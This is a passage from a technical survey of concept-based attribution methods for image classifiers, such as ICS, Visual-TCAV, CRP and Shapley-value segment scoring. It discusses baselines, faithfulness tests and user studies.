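Schrouff and colleagues also repeated their two-network comparison with ICS. The median difference between a concept's scores in the network that uses it and the one that doesn't ranged from 0.33 to 0.56 with a black baseline and from 0.34 to 0.47 with the entropy-maximising baseline. Every 95% interval stayed above 0.26, so the results were far more consistent than TCAV's. But because ICS has no target value for this difference, the test shows only that ICS separates used from unused concepts, not that its scores are the right size.

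Several baselines were far from neutral. The orientation network gave the black image a 62% probability of being vertical, and the white image 100%. Averaging the activations over many images gave a probability of only 1% in the first two layers. Random noise usually produced a confident prediction for one class or the other. When the network is also nearly certain that a bar is vertical, its output barely differs from its output for the white baseline, so there is almost no change to explain. Anyone using ICS should therefore check the network's output for the baseline first, as Sundararajan and colleagues advise for integrated gradients in general.

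A harder test used photographs of objects, such as dogs and backpacks, pasted onto scenes, such as bedrooms and bowling alleys. The dataset paired objects and scenes evenly, so neither could be predicted from the other. The researchers trained two networks for each of two standard architectures, one to classify the object and one to classify the scene. A dog concept should therefore matter in the object network but not in the scene network.

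The table gives the range of median differences for ICS across three objects and three scenes in ResNet50. The concept-forgetting baseline used $\lambda = 100$.

| Layer | Concept-forgetting | Black image | Entropy-maximising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle (conv4) | 0.06 to 0.53 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Late (conv5) | 0.48 to 0.75 | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Last | 0.73 to 0.92 | 0.15 to 0.21 | 0.03 to 0.06 |

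In the last layer, ICS separated relevant from irrelevant concepts with all three baselines, while TCAV's median difference was close to 0 for four concepts and 1 for the other two. But the size of the ICS difference depended heavily on the baseline. For "backpack", it was 0.75, 0.18 or 0.05. An ICS score of 0.05 therefore means little unless the analyst also reports the baseline and the value of $\lambda$, if there is one.

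ICS was also weaker in earlier layers. In conv3, even with the concept-forgetting baseline, the intervals for five of the six concepts included zero. TCAV did slightly better there, with intervals above zero for two of the scenes. Schrouff and colleagues attribute the small ICS scores mainly to imprecise CAVs in very large layers, because ICS shrinks when the CAV's direction is slightly off. Adding flipped and recoloured images as training examples helped in most layers with the concept-forgetting baseline, but only marginally with the black baseline.

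### Zebras, basketball and a user study

The researchers had no ground truth for ordinary photographs. They applied ICS with a white baseline to 100 pictures of zebras and compared the scores with those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. "Striped" and "horse" scored high, as they did with TCAV. The ICS scores for "dotted" and "zigzagged" were indistinguishable from those of the shuffled CAVs, which suggests that neither concept had an effect. TCAV gave "dotted" a score of 0.18 and "zigzagged" a score close to 0, which an analyst would read as evidence that both count against "zebra". The ICS result is more believable, given TCAV's record on unused concepts.

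The local scores also varied between images. In three photographs taken from different distances, "striped" scored higher and "horse" lower as the zebra filled more of the frame. These examples illustrate what ICS can show, but the paper describes them as cherry-picked, so they don't establish how often such results occur.

TCAV had given all four game-related concepts in the basketball class a score of 1. ICS ranked the ball highest, followed by the hoop, and then the floor and the jersey. This order is plausible because many of the class's photographs show only a ball. The ICS scores for perceived race and gender were indistinguishable from those of the shuffled CAVs, although both concepts had scored highly with TCAV. Schrouff and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the network unbiased. An imprecise CAV could itself produce a low score, and the CAV for race separated its examples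 with only 75% accuracy, compared with about 99% for the game-related concepts.

The researchers then tested whether ICS helps people predict a network's behaviour. They recruited 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners and showed them 40 images, some deliberately ambiguous. For each image, participants guessed whether an Inception network would classify it as a zebra. All participants received basic facts about the network and a few sample predictions. One group saw no explanation, another saw class-wide ICS scores for six concepts, and a third also saw the local scores for each image.

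| Group | Participants | Accuracy | Agreement between participants (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 27 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Global scores | 28 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Global and local scores | 23 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Global scores didn't help and may have hurt slightly, while adding local scores produced a significant improvement. The gain was larger for images the network classified correctly, where accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.84. For the 11 images it got wrong, where people most need an explanation, accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.74, which was not significant.

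The local scores may have helped because participants could infer the prediction from their overall size, without learning anything about concepts such as stripes or legs. ICS measures parts of the change in probability between the baseline and the photograph. If the network gives both almost no chance of being a zebra, the change is small and the scores will usually be near zero. In one of the study's examples, the network classified a cross between a donkey and a zebra as "not zebra", and every concept scored zero. Testing another group that saw only the total change in probability would have shown how much the breakdown into concepts added.

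### Visual-TCAV: where the concept is and what it contributed

An ICS score doesn't show where in the image the network detected the concept. Visual-TCAV, by De Santis and colleagues, adds a heatmap for each concept and uses it to calculate the attribution score.

The method computes the CAV as a difference of means, using as few as 30 concept images, and averages it over all positions in the layer's grid, which leaves one weight per channel. A channel with a large positive weight tends to be active when the concept appears anywhere in the image.

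To draw the concept map for a new image, the method multiplies each channel's activations by its weight, adds the results at each position and sets negative sums to zero. It then rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, using typical values from the concept images as the upper limit and from the random images as the lower. These fixed limits let an analyst compare images. Scaling each map to its own maximum would make the concept seem to appear somewhere in every image, as a test on images without the concept confirmed.

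For the attribution, Visual-TCAV applies integrated gradients to the layer's activations, with all activations at zero as the baseline and the class's logit as the output. It discards negative scores and rescales the rest so that they sum to the rise in the class's logit divided by the largest rise for any class. For the class with the largest rise, the total is therefore 1. If $A_i(s)$ is the rescaled score of channel $i$ at position $s$, $M(s)$ is the concept map, and $q_i$ is the channel's weight with negatives set to zero and the largest scaled to 1, the concept's score is

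$$a = \sum_s M(s) \sum_i q_i\,A_i(s).$$

Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions, with scores of $(0.4, 0.1)$ at the first position and $(0.2, 0.3)$ at the second. The stripes concept has weights $(1, 0.5)$, and its map is 1 at the first position and 0 at the second, so it scores $0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45$. A "horse shape" concept with weights $(0.5, 1)$ and a map of 1 at both positions scores 0.7. The two concept scores add up to 1.15, although the layer's four scores add up to only 1. De Santis and colleagues state that the concept scores are not additive, and that the method provides no way to verify whether the tested concepts cover everything the network uses.

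Visual-TCAV can help explain mistakes. When a network classified a photograph of an ox as a dalmatian, for example, "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. But the method discards negative attributions, so it can't show that a concept lowered a class's score. For concepts that appear in only some of a class's images, De Santis and colleagues average over just those images, so the global score measures the concept's contribution when present, not its overall importance to the class.

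The main test of Visual-TCAV used the five networks trained with different shares of letter-tagged images. Its scores followed the networks' behaviour much better than the TCAV scores had. As the share of tagged training images rose, the attribution of the cucumber itself fell along with accuracy on the cucumber class, while the attribution of the taxis' "T" tag rose. The ground truth was approximate, and the researchers judged the match by comparing trends.

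The zebra class showed a limit of Visual-TCAV. The network trained only on tagged images classified any image with neither the cucumber tag nor the taxi tag as a zebra, whether or not it had the zebra's "Z" tag. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" almost no attribution, but it could not attribute the prediction to the missing tags, because a concept absent from both the image and a zero baseline gets no attribution.

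De Santis and colleagues also asked GPT-5, a multimodal language model, to judge from an explanation whether the object or the tag had mattered more. It was right 98% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 72% with the heatmap method Grad-CAM and 66% with integrated gradients. Visual-TCAV had an advantage in this comparison because it gave a separate number for each of the two candidate answers.

Changing the baseline had much less effect here than with ICS. Replacing the zero baseline with average activations or random noise changed the scores by 0.009 to 0.027 on average, depending on the network, and barely affected which images scored highest for a concept. Some of this stability follows from the design, because the concept map doesn't use the baseline and the rescaling fixes the total for the class with the largest rise. The test also compared the order of images for one concept, whereas an analyst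 explaining a single prediction needs the order of the concepts.

A test on larger networks checked this ranking by gradually subtracting each concept's direction from the activations, for 49 combinations of concept and class. In one ImageNet network, the class's logit averaged 14.2 while the top-ranked concept was being removed, compared with 18.4 for the second and 18.9 for the third, so concepts with higher scores affected the output more. The ranking was less consistent in InceptionV3. Each class had only two or three concepts to rank. The test also removed the same directions that the method had used for scoring, so it could not reveal whether a CAV represented something other than its intended concept.

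A likely source of such errors is the background in the whole photographs used to build the CAVs. When Elisha and colleagues replaced ConEx's segment-based CAVs with CAVs built as in Visual-TCAV, ConEx's heatmaps became less faithful. The score for adding pixels fell from 59.2 to 57.0 (higher is better), and the score for deleting them rose from 8.3 to 10.6 (lower is better).

### Concept Relevance Propagation: channels as concepts

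Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), the method from the first section that traced the age estimates to eyes and wrinkles, treats each channel of a layer as a concept instead of using a CAV. Achtibat and colleagues compute each channel's contribution by extending layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older heatmap method.

LRP starts with the output and distributes it backwards through the network. Each neuron adds up contributions from the layer below, and LRP divides the neuron's relevance among its inputs in the same proportions. If input $i$ contributes $c_{ij}$ to the sum at neuron $j$, it receives

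$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_m c_{mj}}\,R_j .$$

A neuron with a relevance of 6 whose two inputs contribute 2 and 1 passes 4 to the first input and 2 to the second. An inactive input receives no relevance because it contributes nothing, so zero activation acts as an implicit baseline. Each step preserves the total relevance, and repeating the process down to the pixels produces a heatmap.

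CRP interrupts this process at a chosen layer. To explain the role of "fur" in the prediction "dog", it keeps the relevance in the fur channel, sets the relevance of all other channels to zero and continues to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows where the fur mattered, and its sum is the channel's attribution score. Apart from approximations in the propagation rules, the scores of all the channels in a layer add up to the output. ICS scores don't add up this way because CAVs, unlike channels, can overlap and leave parts of the layer uncovered.

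A channel has no name, so CRP illustrates it with example images. Achtibat and colleagues choose the images in which the channel was most relevant to a prediction, rather than the usual choice of those that activate it most. In one group of similar channels, several responded to buttons and keys and were active for both laptops and remote controls, so the activations alone would have suggested that the channels were redundant. But for remote controls, the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and for laptops the signs were reversed.

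CRP also revealed a shortcut in a network trained on ImageNet. For the class "safe", some of the relevance came from channels that detected white lettering, because photographs in the class carried a watermark. Switching off the 20 most relevant of these channels showed that the watermark helped the network classify the test photograph but was not decisive. Such lettering also contributed to "whistle", "mop", "can opener" and other classes. One of the channels also detected a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs, so deleting it could harm legitimate predictions.

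That channel also illustrates the main weakness of the approach. A single channel may represent several things, and a concept may be spread over several channels, which splits its score among entries that the analyst has to recognise as related. The entries sum to the output whether or not they are meaningful. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) replaces the channels with perpendicular subspaces chosen to capture what is relevant to the prediction. The subspaces cover the whole layer, so their scores still add up to the output. For a basketball photograph, four subspaces roughly corresponded to the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball.

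In a user study, Achtibat and colleagues trained two networks, only one of which relied on a thick black border around the image. They gave each of five explanation methods to 25 people and asked whether the border had affected the prediction. With CRP, participants recognised the border's influence 89% of the time and correctly ruled it out 73% of the time. The next best method, Grad-CAM, reached 75% and 53%. Integrated gradients was close to guessing on both, yet its users were the most confident. Participants rated CRP the least clear. Unlike the participants, an auditor often won't know which flaw to look for.

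Attribution can also measure how much one concept contributes to another. In one network, CRP traced an "animal on branch" channel to channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers in lower layers. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) measures how much a concept vector in one layer contributes to a concept vector in a later layer. Of the attribution rules it compared, integrated gradients best identified the earlier concepts whose removal weakened the later concept.

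### CE-FAM: concepts from words

*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, ICCV 2025) defines concepts by words instead of example images or channels. It uses CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space so that a picture of a fish lies close to the word "fish". A small network learns to convert the classifier's activations into CLIP's representation of the same image. The similarity between this converted representation and a word measures how strongly the word's concept is present.

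The gradient of this similarity shows which channels support the concept. CE-FAM combines their activations into a map of where the concept appears. To score the concept's contribution, the method replaces its most important channels (20, for example) one by one with the average value of the layer's channels. It records how far the class's probability falls over the whole sequence, so the score is negative if the probability rises. This is removal with an average baseline. Concepts can share channels, so their scores need not sum to the output.

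In one example, a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch. The concept "yellow" had a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting". When Kuroki and Yamasaki masked the yellow regions of the image, the network classified it correctly.

Kuroki and Yamasaki measured the accuracy of the maps but not of the contributions, for which they had no ground truth. For the same ResNet50, only 25% of the concepts present in the test images had a reasonably accurate map, though two earlier methods that match concepts to single channels did worse, at 20% and 11%. Kuroki and Yamasaki also note that CLIP tends to overlook fine details when an image contains something more prominent.

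## Scoring image segments with Shapley values

ICS and Visual-TCAV need access to a layer's activations, and their scores rarely add up to the output. If the concepts are segments of an image, an analyst can instead hide some of them, run the classifier again and see what changes. The Shapley value combines many such runs into one score per segment. When computed exactly, these scores add up to the full change in the output.

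### Segments as players

Each segment is a player, and the payoff of a group of segments is the logit or probability of the class when only that group is visible. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in this payoff when the segment is revealed, over all orders of revealing the segments.

Suppose an image has three segments, a frame and two wheels. The classifier gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.9 when the frame and at least one wheel are visible, and 0.1 otherwise, so the three scores add up to 0.8. If the segments are added one at a time, the frame raises the probability by 0.8 whenever a wheel is already visible. This happens in two thirds of the possible orders, so the frame scores 0.53. If the frame comes first, the next wheel raises the probability by 0.8. Each wheel is in that position in one sixth of the orders, so it scores 0.13. Hiding one segment at a time would give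 the frame a score of 0.8 and each wheel 0, because the other wheel would still be visible.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the classifier's output for every combination of visible and hidden segments. Each added segment doubles the number of combinations because it can be visible or hidden. Twenty segments have about a million combinations, and 50 have about $10^{15}$. At 1,000 images per second, a classifier would need about 17 minutes for 20 segments and 36,000 years for 50.

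The usual remedy is to sample random orders or groups of segments. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) used 50,000 samples for one photograph of a brown bear, and collecting 1,000 samples took roughly an hour. KernelSHAP, a common alternative, samples groups of segments and fits a linear model to the outputs, weighting the samples so that the model's coefficients estimate the Shapley values. CONE-SHAP, IMACS and Explain Any Concept each reduce the computation in a different way.

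### What it means to remove a segment

A convolutional network needs a complete rectangular image, so hiding a segment means painting over it. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) lists eleven simple ways to do this, including black, random colours, noise, the average colour of the image or the dataset, and shuffled pixels. The analyst's choice becomes the baseline for every score.

Each choice of fill can distort the result. A flat grey patch may be unlike anything in the training data, or it may resemble one of the classes. Blurring looks more natural, but *IBO* (2024) warns that in microscope images of tissue it obscures information without removing it. Similarly, a blurred lawn is still green, so the output of a classifier that relies on green would hardly change, and the lawn would get too low a score. A fill that follows an object's outline exactly can also leave a recognisable silhouette.

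Kong, Gong and Wang (2024), in *LCE*, found a serious case in breast ultrasound. Their classifier, trained to sort scans into normal, benign and malignant, gave a completely black image a 96% probability of being benign. Benign tumours appear as dark patches on ultrasound, so a black mask looks much like one. If the classifier gives a real scan a 98% probability of being benign, the segments' scores add up to only two percentage points, and even a clearly visible benign tumour may score close to zero. If the probability is 90%, the scores add up to −6 points, as though the scan contained evidence against the classifier's diagnosis.

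Kong and colleagues replaced the black pixels with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the dataset. This is sensible, but noise isn't necessarily neutral either, as the coloured bars showed, so the analyst still has to check the classifier's output for the fully hidden image.

Generative models can paint a plausible background instead. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) does this for LIME, which by default fills a superpixel with its own average colour. The method also lets the analyst enlarge the mask, which can help hide an object's edges. But an inpainting model may restore what the analyst meant to remove, for instance by continuing a striped pattern across the gap.

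Vision transformers offer a cleaner option because they process an image as a set of patches. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) both recommend dropping the hidden patches, so that the network never receives a fill with artificial colour and texture. The network still has to classify an incomplete image, and segments have to follow the patch grid.

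### CONE-SHAP: only neighbours join the game

*Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) introduced CONE-SHAP, which finds concepts in much the same way as ACE, with 20 clusters per class. CONE-SHAP then estimates a Shapley value for every segment, instead of computing a TCAV score as ACE does.

CONE-SHAP defines the payoff for a group of segments as the fall in the class's logit when that group is removed from the whole image. If the game includes every segment, this gives the same Shapley values as revealing segments one by one. To save computation, CONE-SHAP limits each segment's game to that segment and its neighbours, and keeps the rest of the image visible. A segment's neighbours are those that touch it (spatial neighbours) and those in the same cluster (semantic neighbours).

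The bicycle example shows why both kinds of neighbour are useful. If a wheel's only neighbour is the frame, the other wheel is never hidden, and the wheel scores 0. Adding the other wheel as a semantic neighbour raises the score to the correct 0.13. But scores can still be too low when segments that can substitute for each other are neither adjacent nor similar. If either a ball or a distant jersey is enough for the model to predict "basketball", both score 0, and the scores no longer add up to the output.

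Li and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most $2\epsilon$ if the mutual information between a segment and the others, a measure of how strongly they depend on each other, is at most $\epsilon$. (The printed theorem refers to the segment's neighbours, but the condition must be meant to apply to the segments that the method leaves out.) The ball and the jersey would violate this condition for any small $\epsilon$.

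A segment can still have many neighbours, so CONE-SHAP draws five at random and works through their combinations, about 32 per segment. In a test on five classes, the classifier's accuracy when shown only the top-ranked concepts rose from 31.6% with one neighbour to 40.8% with four and 42.8% with five. Accuracy was still rising at five neighbours, though Li and colleagues consider that number sufficient. Repeating the draw two or three times made no consistent difference.

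For a single image, a concept's score is the sum of its segments' scores. In one photograph of a jeep, the front window scored 0.49 and was the most important concept. In another, where the window wasn't visible, the body ranked first. For the class as a whole, CONE-SHAP averages the scores of all segments in the concept's cluster. If every jeep has two wheels that score 0.2 each, wheels score 0.4 in each image but 0.2 for the class, so a concept that superpixels cut into many pieces ranks lower than one that stays whole. The average also ignores how often a concept occurs, because images without it contribute no segments.

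Li and colleagues compared four ways of scoring concepts for 20 ImageNet classes, using Inception-V3. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent after removing the highest-ranked concepts (lower is better) and after adding them (higher is better).

| Scoring rule | Top concept removed | Top five removed | Top concept added | Top five added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE (TCAV) | 61.0 | 17.9 | 11.6 | 48.6 |
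| Removal of one segment at a time | 34.6 | 8.4 | 44.4 | 61.4 |
| Shapley values from random samples | 34.5 | 5.9 | 44.6 | 63.4 |
| CONE-SHAP | 34.2 | 4.7 | 46.6 | 67.8 |

Replacing TCAV with plain removal brings by far the largest improvement. Shapley values add a few points, mostly once several concepts are involved, and the choice of neighbours adds a few more. The test favours every method except ACE's, because it hides concepts the same way those methods do to compute their scores. Even so, the results suggest that removing segments one at a time saves computing time and loses little accuracy, at least for ranking the concepts of a class. The loss can be much greater for a single image with redundant parts, such as the two wheels.

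Leaving out either kind of neighbour had little effect. Accuracy with the top five concepts fell from 67.8% to 66.0% without spatial neighbours and to 66.4% without semantic ones. Differences this small across 20 classes are weak evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion that both kinds are necessary.

### IMACS: scoring first, clustering afterwards

ACE and CONE-SHAP cluster every segment and then score the clusters. *IMACS* (Schoop, Wedin and colleagues, 2022), which aims to compare two classifiers, scores segments first and clusters only the influential ones. The analyst should therefore never see a cluster of sky that neither classifier uses.

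For each classifier, IMACS picks 100 images, with equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. It divides each image into a 4-by-4 grid of squares. A faster, gradient-based method selects the five squares that seem to matter most, and only these get Shapley values. This requires 32 combinations of visible and hidden squares instead of 65,536, but an important square gets no score if the gradient method ranks it too low. Schoop and colleagues blur the hidden squares to avoid the problems with grey patches.

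A third network, trained on ImageNet, then supplies the activations for clustering, so both classifiers share the same set of concepts. The analyst sees each cluster as two rows of squares, one per classifier, with their average scores.

To test IMACS on a known difference, Schoop and colleagues trained two classifiers on photographs of five kinds of flower, adding a watermark to half of the sunflower images for one of them. On their own test sets, the ordinary classifier reached 94.9% accuracy and the one trained with watermarks reached 91.8%. When the researchers put the watermark on half the images of every class, the ordinary classifier reached 95.1%, but the other fell to 79.6%.

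IMACS found a cluster made up almost entirely of watermarks. The watermarks scored near zero for the ordinary classifier, but higher than any part of the sunflowers for the other classifier. They were also common in images that this other classifier had mistaken for sunflowers, which links the score to actual errors. Watermarks are easy to find because they look the same every time, fit into a grid square and resemble nothing else in the photographs.

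The researchers also compared a trained classifier with an untrained one, whose scores were near zero in every cluster. Any sound attribution method should produce this result, because an untrained network's output barely depends on the image. The clusters still contained similar-looking squares because the third network had formed them.

In a more realistic test, Schoop and colleagues trained two classifiers on satellite images, one on EuroSAT, which covers European cities, and the other on UC Merced, which covers regions of the United States. They used seven types of land use that both datasets include. The classifiers were 93.3% and 95.1% accurate on their own data, but the European one was only 38.7% accurate on the American images. IMACS showed that the European classifier gave high scores to greenery for the class "residential", and almost all of the high-scoring green squares came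 from images it had wrongly labelled residential. The American classifier gave high scores to angled roofs, residential streets and small buildings next to greenery.

This is a plausible explanation for the errors, and one that an accuracy figure couldn't provide. But nobody had introduced the difference deliberately, so there was no known answer to check the explanation against. The two rows in a cluster also come from separately chosen images. A follow-up could replace the greenery in the misclassified images and see whether "residential" disappears.

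### Explain Any Concept: a small surrogate for each image

*Explain Any Concept* (EAC) uses masks from SAM as the players in the Shapley calculation. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023) wanted segments that people would recognise, such as a whole train rather than the fragments superpixels might give. EAC treats each mask in an image as a concept and doesn't group masks across images, so it explains only single predictions.

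Sun and colleagues estimate Shapley values from 50,000 samples. With the original classifier, a ResNet50, this took more than 24 hours for one image. EAC therefore trains a surrogate for each image, a much smaller function that has to imitate the classifier only on versions of that image with some segments hidden. Its input is a list $b$ of zeros and ones that records which segments are visible, and its output is

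$$f'(b) = f_{\mathrm{fc}}\big(h(b)\big).$$

Here $h$ is a small network that predicts the classifier's last-layer activations from the list, and $f_{\mathrm{fc}}$ is a fixed copy of the classifier's final layer. To train $h$, EAC hides random sets of segments, records the classifier's class probabilities and adjusts $h$ until the surrogate's probabilities match. The Shapley calculation then uses only the surrogate and takes about four minutes per image.

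The accuracy of the scores depends on how closely the surrogate imitates the classifier. Sun and colleagues describe the surrogate as a simple linear network. If $h$ is linear, each visible segment adds a fixed amount to every logit, and segments can interact only when the logits are converted to probabilities. Such a surrogate could not reproduce a classifier whose "bicycle" logit rises only when a frame and a wheel appear together. It would spread that joint effect over the segments, and the Shapley formula could not recover the interaction.

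Sun and colleagues evaluated EAC with insertion and deletion. Insertion starts from a fully hidden image, reveals segments from the most to the least important and averages the class's probability over the steps, so a good ranking gives a high score. Deletion hides segments in the same order, so a good ranking gives a low score. The table shows the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. LIME fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs for partly hidden images, and DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input.

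| | EAC | LIME | DeepLIFT | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, ImageNet | 83.4 | 76.6 | 75.2 | 64.5 |
| Insertion, COCO | 83.4 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 54.6 |
| Deletion, ImageNet | 23.8 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 26.6 |
| Deletion, COCO | 16.6 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 20.1 |

EAC had the best score in all four rows. LIME came second on insertion. The paper's text lists DeepLIFT as second instead, so it gives EAC's lead on ImageNet as 8.2 points rather than 6.8. On deletion, DeepLIFT narrowly took second place, and EAC's lead was at most 1.5 points. EAC also did best with three other classifiers, including a vision transformer.

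In the user study, six graduate students in relevant fields judged explanations of 200 images. For each image, three of them picked the most understandable of eight explanations. At least two agreed on 184 images, and they chose EAC for 137 of those. DeepLIFT came next with 13. The study shows that people like neatly outlined objects, but not that the outlined object was the reason for the prediction, since a method that always highlighted the most prominent object might have done just as well.

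### Better segments or better scoring?

The rival methods in this comparison scored superpixels, so EAC's lead could come from SAM's masks, the surrogate or both. To help separate these effects, Sun and colleagues ran an ablation that changed only the surrogate. A plain linear surrogate lowered the insertion score from 81.8 to 78.1 on ImageNet and from 87.1 to 74.9 on COCO. A surrogate that didn't reuse the classifier's last layer scored only 50.4 on ImageNet and 42.9 on COCO. Reusing the last layer is therefore essential to EAC's design and accounts for its advantage of 4 to 12 points over the linear surrogate.

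The linear version on SAM masks is close to what LIME does on superpixels. LIME scored 76.6 on ImageNet and 79.0 on COCO, so better masks would account for a gain of 1.5 points on one dataset and a loss of 4 on the other. This estimate is rough because the main experiment and the ablation must have used different images or settings. EAC's own deletion score on ImageNet was 23.8 in the main experiment and 12.5 in the ablation. Still, these results give little support to the idea that SAM's masks explain most of EAC's lead. Running EAC's surrogate on superpixels would test this more directly.

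Superpixels may also have been a stronger baseline than they seem, because Sun and colleagues tuned the superpixel setting for each dataset. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, scored far below LIME on the same superpixels, so using the Shapley value doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) tests the effect of the segments more cleanly, because it applies KernelSHAP to several kinds of unit. Its own units are connected bright or dark shapes, with smaller shapes nested inside larger ones. On ImageNet, averaged over three classifiers, the insertion score was 0.55 with regions from a simple brightness threshold, 0.74 with superpixels and 0.88 with nested shapes. Deletion improved too, from 0.41 to 0.22 to 0.13. The choice of units can therefore change the results a great deal even when the scoring rule stays the same. Some of the gain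 may come from finer ranking, since a pixel's score in MorphoSHAP is the total for all the shapes that contain it, whereas 50 superpixels allow at most 50 different values.

Segment size complicates all such comparisons. When Kong and colleagues applied EAC to breast ultrasound, it had the highest insertion score of eight methods, 0.87, because some of its explanations showed nearly the whole scan. They proposed multiplying the scores by the share of the image that the explanation leaves hidden, which put EAC last. But this adjustment penalises a large explanation even when the classifier uses most of the image.

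The size of its segments may also have helped EAC in a security test. Sun and colleagues planted triggers in images so that a classifier would mislabel them, then removed the three segments each method ranked highest. For one type of attack, the success rate fell from 99% to 4% with EAC and to 47% with the next best method. However, three SAM masks may cover far more of an image than three superpixels, and removing more of the image is more likely to remove the trigger.

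### Overlapping masks and ShapBPT's alternative

Rashid and colleagues extend their criticism of LIME's fixed segmentation to EAC, which scores SAM's masks once and can't refine them. They also object that the masks overlap and aren't organized to show which ones belong inside others.

Overlap between masks distorts the scores. In the earlier example, the person's mask includes the shirt. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 if the shirt is visible and 0 otherwise. If a pixel is visible whenever either of its masks is present, either mask alone reveals the shirt, so each scores 1/2. If a pixel is hidden whenever either of its masks is absent, the shirt appears only when both are present, and each again scores 1/2. In both cases the person gets as much credit as the shirt, although only the shirt affects the output.

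ShapBPT avoids this with a tree of regions that never partly overlap. It starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions that are most alike in colour, with a preference for small, compact results, until one region covers the whole image. The scoring then works from the top down. After the first split, each half gets an ordinary two-player Shapley value, the average of what it adds when the other half is hidden and when it is visible. ShapBPT then splits the regions with the highest scores further, and the same rule applies at every level:

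$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\, T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,\, T_1).$$

Here $T$ is a region that splits into $T_1$ and $T_2$, pixel $i$ lies in $T_1$, and $Q$ is whatever is already visible. The resulting scores are called Owen values. They still add up to the full change in the output, but other branches of the tree are shown or hidden only as whole blocks. After four rounds of splitting, there are 16 regions, and scoring each one requires considering only 16 combinations of the other regions, instead of the 32,768 that exact Shapley values would require.

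The computation still grows quickly with depth, roughly as $4^d$ for $d$ rounds, so it helps to reach the important regions in few splits. A tree that follows colour boundaries usually does this better than one that cuts the image into rectangles. Rashid and colleagues tested both with an artificial model whose output was simply the visible fraction of an object, and the colour-based tree did better at every budget. With a ResNet50, it scored better on deletion but slightly worse on insertion. In a user study, 20 graduate students ranked the colour-based tree's heatmaps first in 51% of cases, ahead of Grad-CAM at 33%.

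ShapBPT's regions follow colour, so unlike EAC's, they may not correspond to anything a person would name. Rashid and colleagues did not run EAC in their experiments, so their objection to it rests on its design, not on measured failures. They suggest arranging SAM's masks into a tree, which might combine recognisable objects with the ability to refine them, but leave this to future work.

### What segment scores reveal about a network's internals

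A Shapley value for a segment depends only on the classifier's outputs for partly hidden images. Two networks that give the same outputs for all these images get the same scores, even if one recognises the wheel by its spokes and the other by its round outline. CONE-SHAP uses activations only to form its clusters, and EAC copies the last layer only to approximate the outputs faster. Sun and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that matches the classifier's decision-making process, but the insertion and deletion tests measure only the outputs.

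This limits what the scores mean, but it also lets people study models whose weights they can't see. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) scores the objects in an image for models that answer in text. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach, removing one concept at a time, with concepts given as words. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, locates the patches that show the concept in 50 images, and the method hides them and averages the change in the output. In tests on ten captioning models, including GPT-4o, hiding a tie made captions less male in nine.

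For each image, Tokas and colleagues choose whichever of seven fills best removes the concept according to SigLIP. This may prevent some poor masks, but the average then combines scores measured from different baselines. The method also can't score concepts such as lighting or happiness, because they have no region to hide.

Tokas and colleagues checked the scores against the effect of blacking out annotated regions. Across three classifiers, the rank correlation was 0.42 to 0.62 for faces and 0.26 to 0.34 for everyday scenes. TCAV's was 0.19 to 0.32 for faces and 0.03 to 0.12 for scenes. They acknowledge that this comparison favours a masking method. Because TCAV measures sensitivity rather than contribution, its low correlations don't show that it misreads the activations, but they do show that an analyst can't use a TCAV score to predict what will happen when the concept is removed from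 the image.

Tokas and colleagues tested PRUE, a model that outlines crop fields from two satellite images of the same place, one from the planting season and one from the harvest. Hiding areas of complex cultivation in either image had almost no effect, but hiding them in both changed the output strongly. They conclude that PRUE has learned that such land looks different in the two seasons. But either image alone may instead provide enough evidence. Both explanations fit all three results, so telling them apart would require testing other inputs or examining the model's activations.

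## Scoring the parts of a decomposed activation

Instead of hiding a piece of the picture, an analyst can leave the picture alone and remove a concept from the activations. Concept dictionaries make this possible. The decoder $D$ rebuilds the activations from the concept values $u_1, \dots, u_k$, and the prediction head $g$ can compute a logit from the result. Kůr and colleagues combine these two steps into one function, which they call the decoded head:

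$$\gamma(u) = g\big(D(u)\big).$$

The decoded head takes a few dozen concept values and returns a logit. Any rule that scores a function's inputs can therefore score the concepts, as Fel and colleagues showed in their unifying framework. They identified TCAV's derivative and CRAFT's score as two such rules, and adapted seven more from the literature on heatmaps.

### Five rules for a single prediction

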